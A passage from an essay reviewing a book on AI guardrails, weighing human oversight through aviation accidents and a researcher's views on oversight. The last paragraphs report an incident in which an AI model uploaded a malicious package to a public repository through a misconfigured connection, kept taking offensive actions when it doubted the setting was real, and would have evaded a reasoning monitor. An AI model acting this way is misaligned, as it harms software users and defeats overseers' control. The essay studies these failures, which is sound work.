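The advice is sensible for most of what AI does, but it doesn't address the argument of Cohen and colleagues, because a legislature that repeals a bad rule can't always undo the harm the rule failed to prevent. Boilers exploded one at a time, so engineers could inspect the wreckage and build better ones. The same essay could also support more caution, since the authorities who worried about suffocation overlooked the danger of explosions. Although *Guardrails* has a chapter on irreversible choices, Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger don't mention agents or loss of control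 in the essay, and they ask for humility from those who write the rules but not from those who build the systems.

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger also give experts too much credit when they write that experts understand how generative AI works, while for most users it is a black box. Anthropic searched its own training data and models for the cause of the biased reasoning behind the worst of its incidents and didn't find a definitive one.

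The book shares some common ground with the researchers who fear catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without acting in it. People would get its insights and keep making the decisions, an arrangement that Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger could easily endorse.

### Who should have the final say?

The book opens with a case that is awkward for anyone who wants humans to make the final decision. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. The planes' automatic warning systems coordinated their advice so that one crew would climb and the other descend. An air traffic controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their warning system advised them to climb. They followed the controller, the cargo crew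 followed its own warning system and also descended, and all 71 people on the two planes died. Berkey stresses that the pilots had to choose between good and bad information without knowing which was which.

The German accident investigators, who reported in 2004, named the crew's decision to keep descending as one of the immediate causes. They also identified underlying causes. International rules and operating instructions for the warning system were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Swiss air traffic control company had for years tolerated controllers working alone at quiet times of night. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, has since made clear that pilots must follow the device even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

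This rule counts against any broad claim that a person's judgement should prevail over a machine's. It is also a thin rule in Daston's sense, and it works because the situation is narrow and the crew has only seconds. But the process behind it was close to what Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger recommend. Investigators examined a failure in public, an international body revised the guidance, and pilots kept control of the aircraft and a limited right to refuse. So the case supports their principle of learning better than their preference for thick rules. It is less reassuring about advanced AI, because the warning system does one thing and its designers can specify in advance what a correct answer looks like, which nobody can do for an agent acting freely on the internet.

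Mayer-Schönberger's own aviation example, a Korean airliner that he said crashed on automatic landing, needs correcting. Boye's summary doesn't identify the flight, but it was most likely Asiana Airlines flight 214, which hit a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco in July 2013, killing three passengers. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the crew was flying a visual approach with the autopilot off, not landing automatically. The pilot had unintentionally deactivated automatic airspeed control, and the crew noticed too late how slow the plane had become.

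If he meant this accident, his lesson about unlearned skills partly holds, because the board also wanted the airline to give its pilots more practice in flying by hand. But these pilots were still making the decisions themselves. They misunderstood what the automation was doing, and a right to override it is of little use to someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong.

### Evidence on human oversight

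Mayer-Schönberger's colleague Johann Laux, who studies how people oversee AI systems in practice, said in a 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they learn that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human can't oversee the system effectively. An ineffective overseer may even make matters worse by encouraging people to rely on a system they would otherwise have doubted.

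Laux also borrowed the researcher Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human overseer may take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology. After two Boeing airliners crashed, he recalled, people first blamed the pilots, until it emerged that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down. The pilots had the final say only in theory. Guardrails that leave a person formally free to decide can also shift blame from the technology to that person when they lack the time, information or physical means to use that freedom.

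The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems, and Laux doubts that a checklist will ensure it. A company can appoint an overseer, hand over two sheets of paper about bias and errors, and record that it has given proper instruction. Checking whether the instructions work would mean testing the overseer afterwards, which is slow and expensive. He would like researchers to evaluate every such policy before anyone relies on it, which is very close to the book's principle of learning. Technical standards for organising oversight were still missing when he spoke. He gave no figures for how often overseers catch mistakes, so his account is better evidence that oversight has rarely been tested than that it performs badly.

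Agents change the task of human oversight again. Laux distinguishes a person in the loop, who considers a recommendation before anyone acts on it, from a person "on the loop", who watches a system that is already acting. A radiologist who checks a scan is in the loop. But nobody reviewed the action beforehand when Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst of Anthropic's incidents, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

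Ordinary human guardrails might have prevented that case. According to its prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the instructions didn't state which systems were off limits. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A good checklist at the start would have been the kind of guardrail the book describes. But Anthropic adds that a model should behave properly when other protections fail, and this one often did not. When researchers re-ran the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

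Machines also did most of the work of finding the incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts with the help of AI agents and missed a set of runs that included the fourth case, from January 2026. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. No human staff could read that much, so people depend on other models to learn how these models behave.

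Anthropic's new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A person relying on that second set would still have had the final say, but would not have known there was a decision to make.
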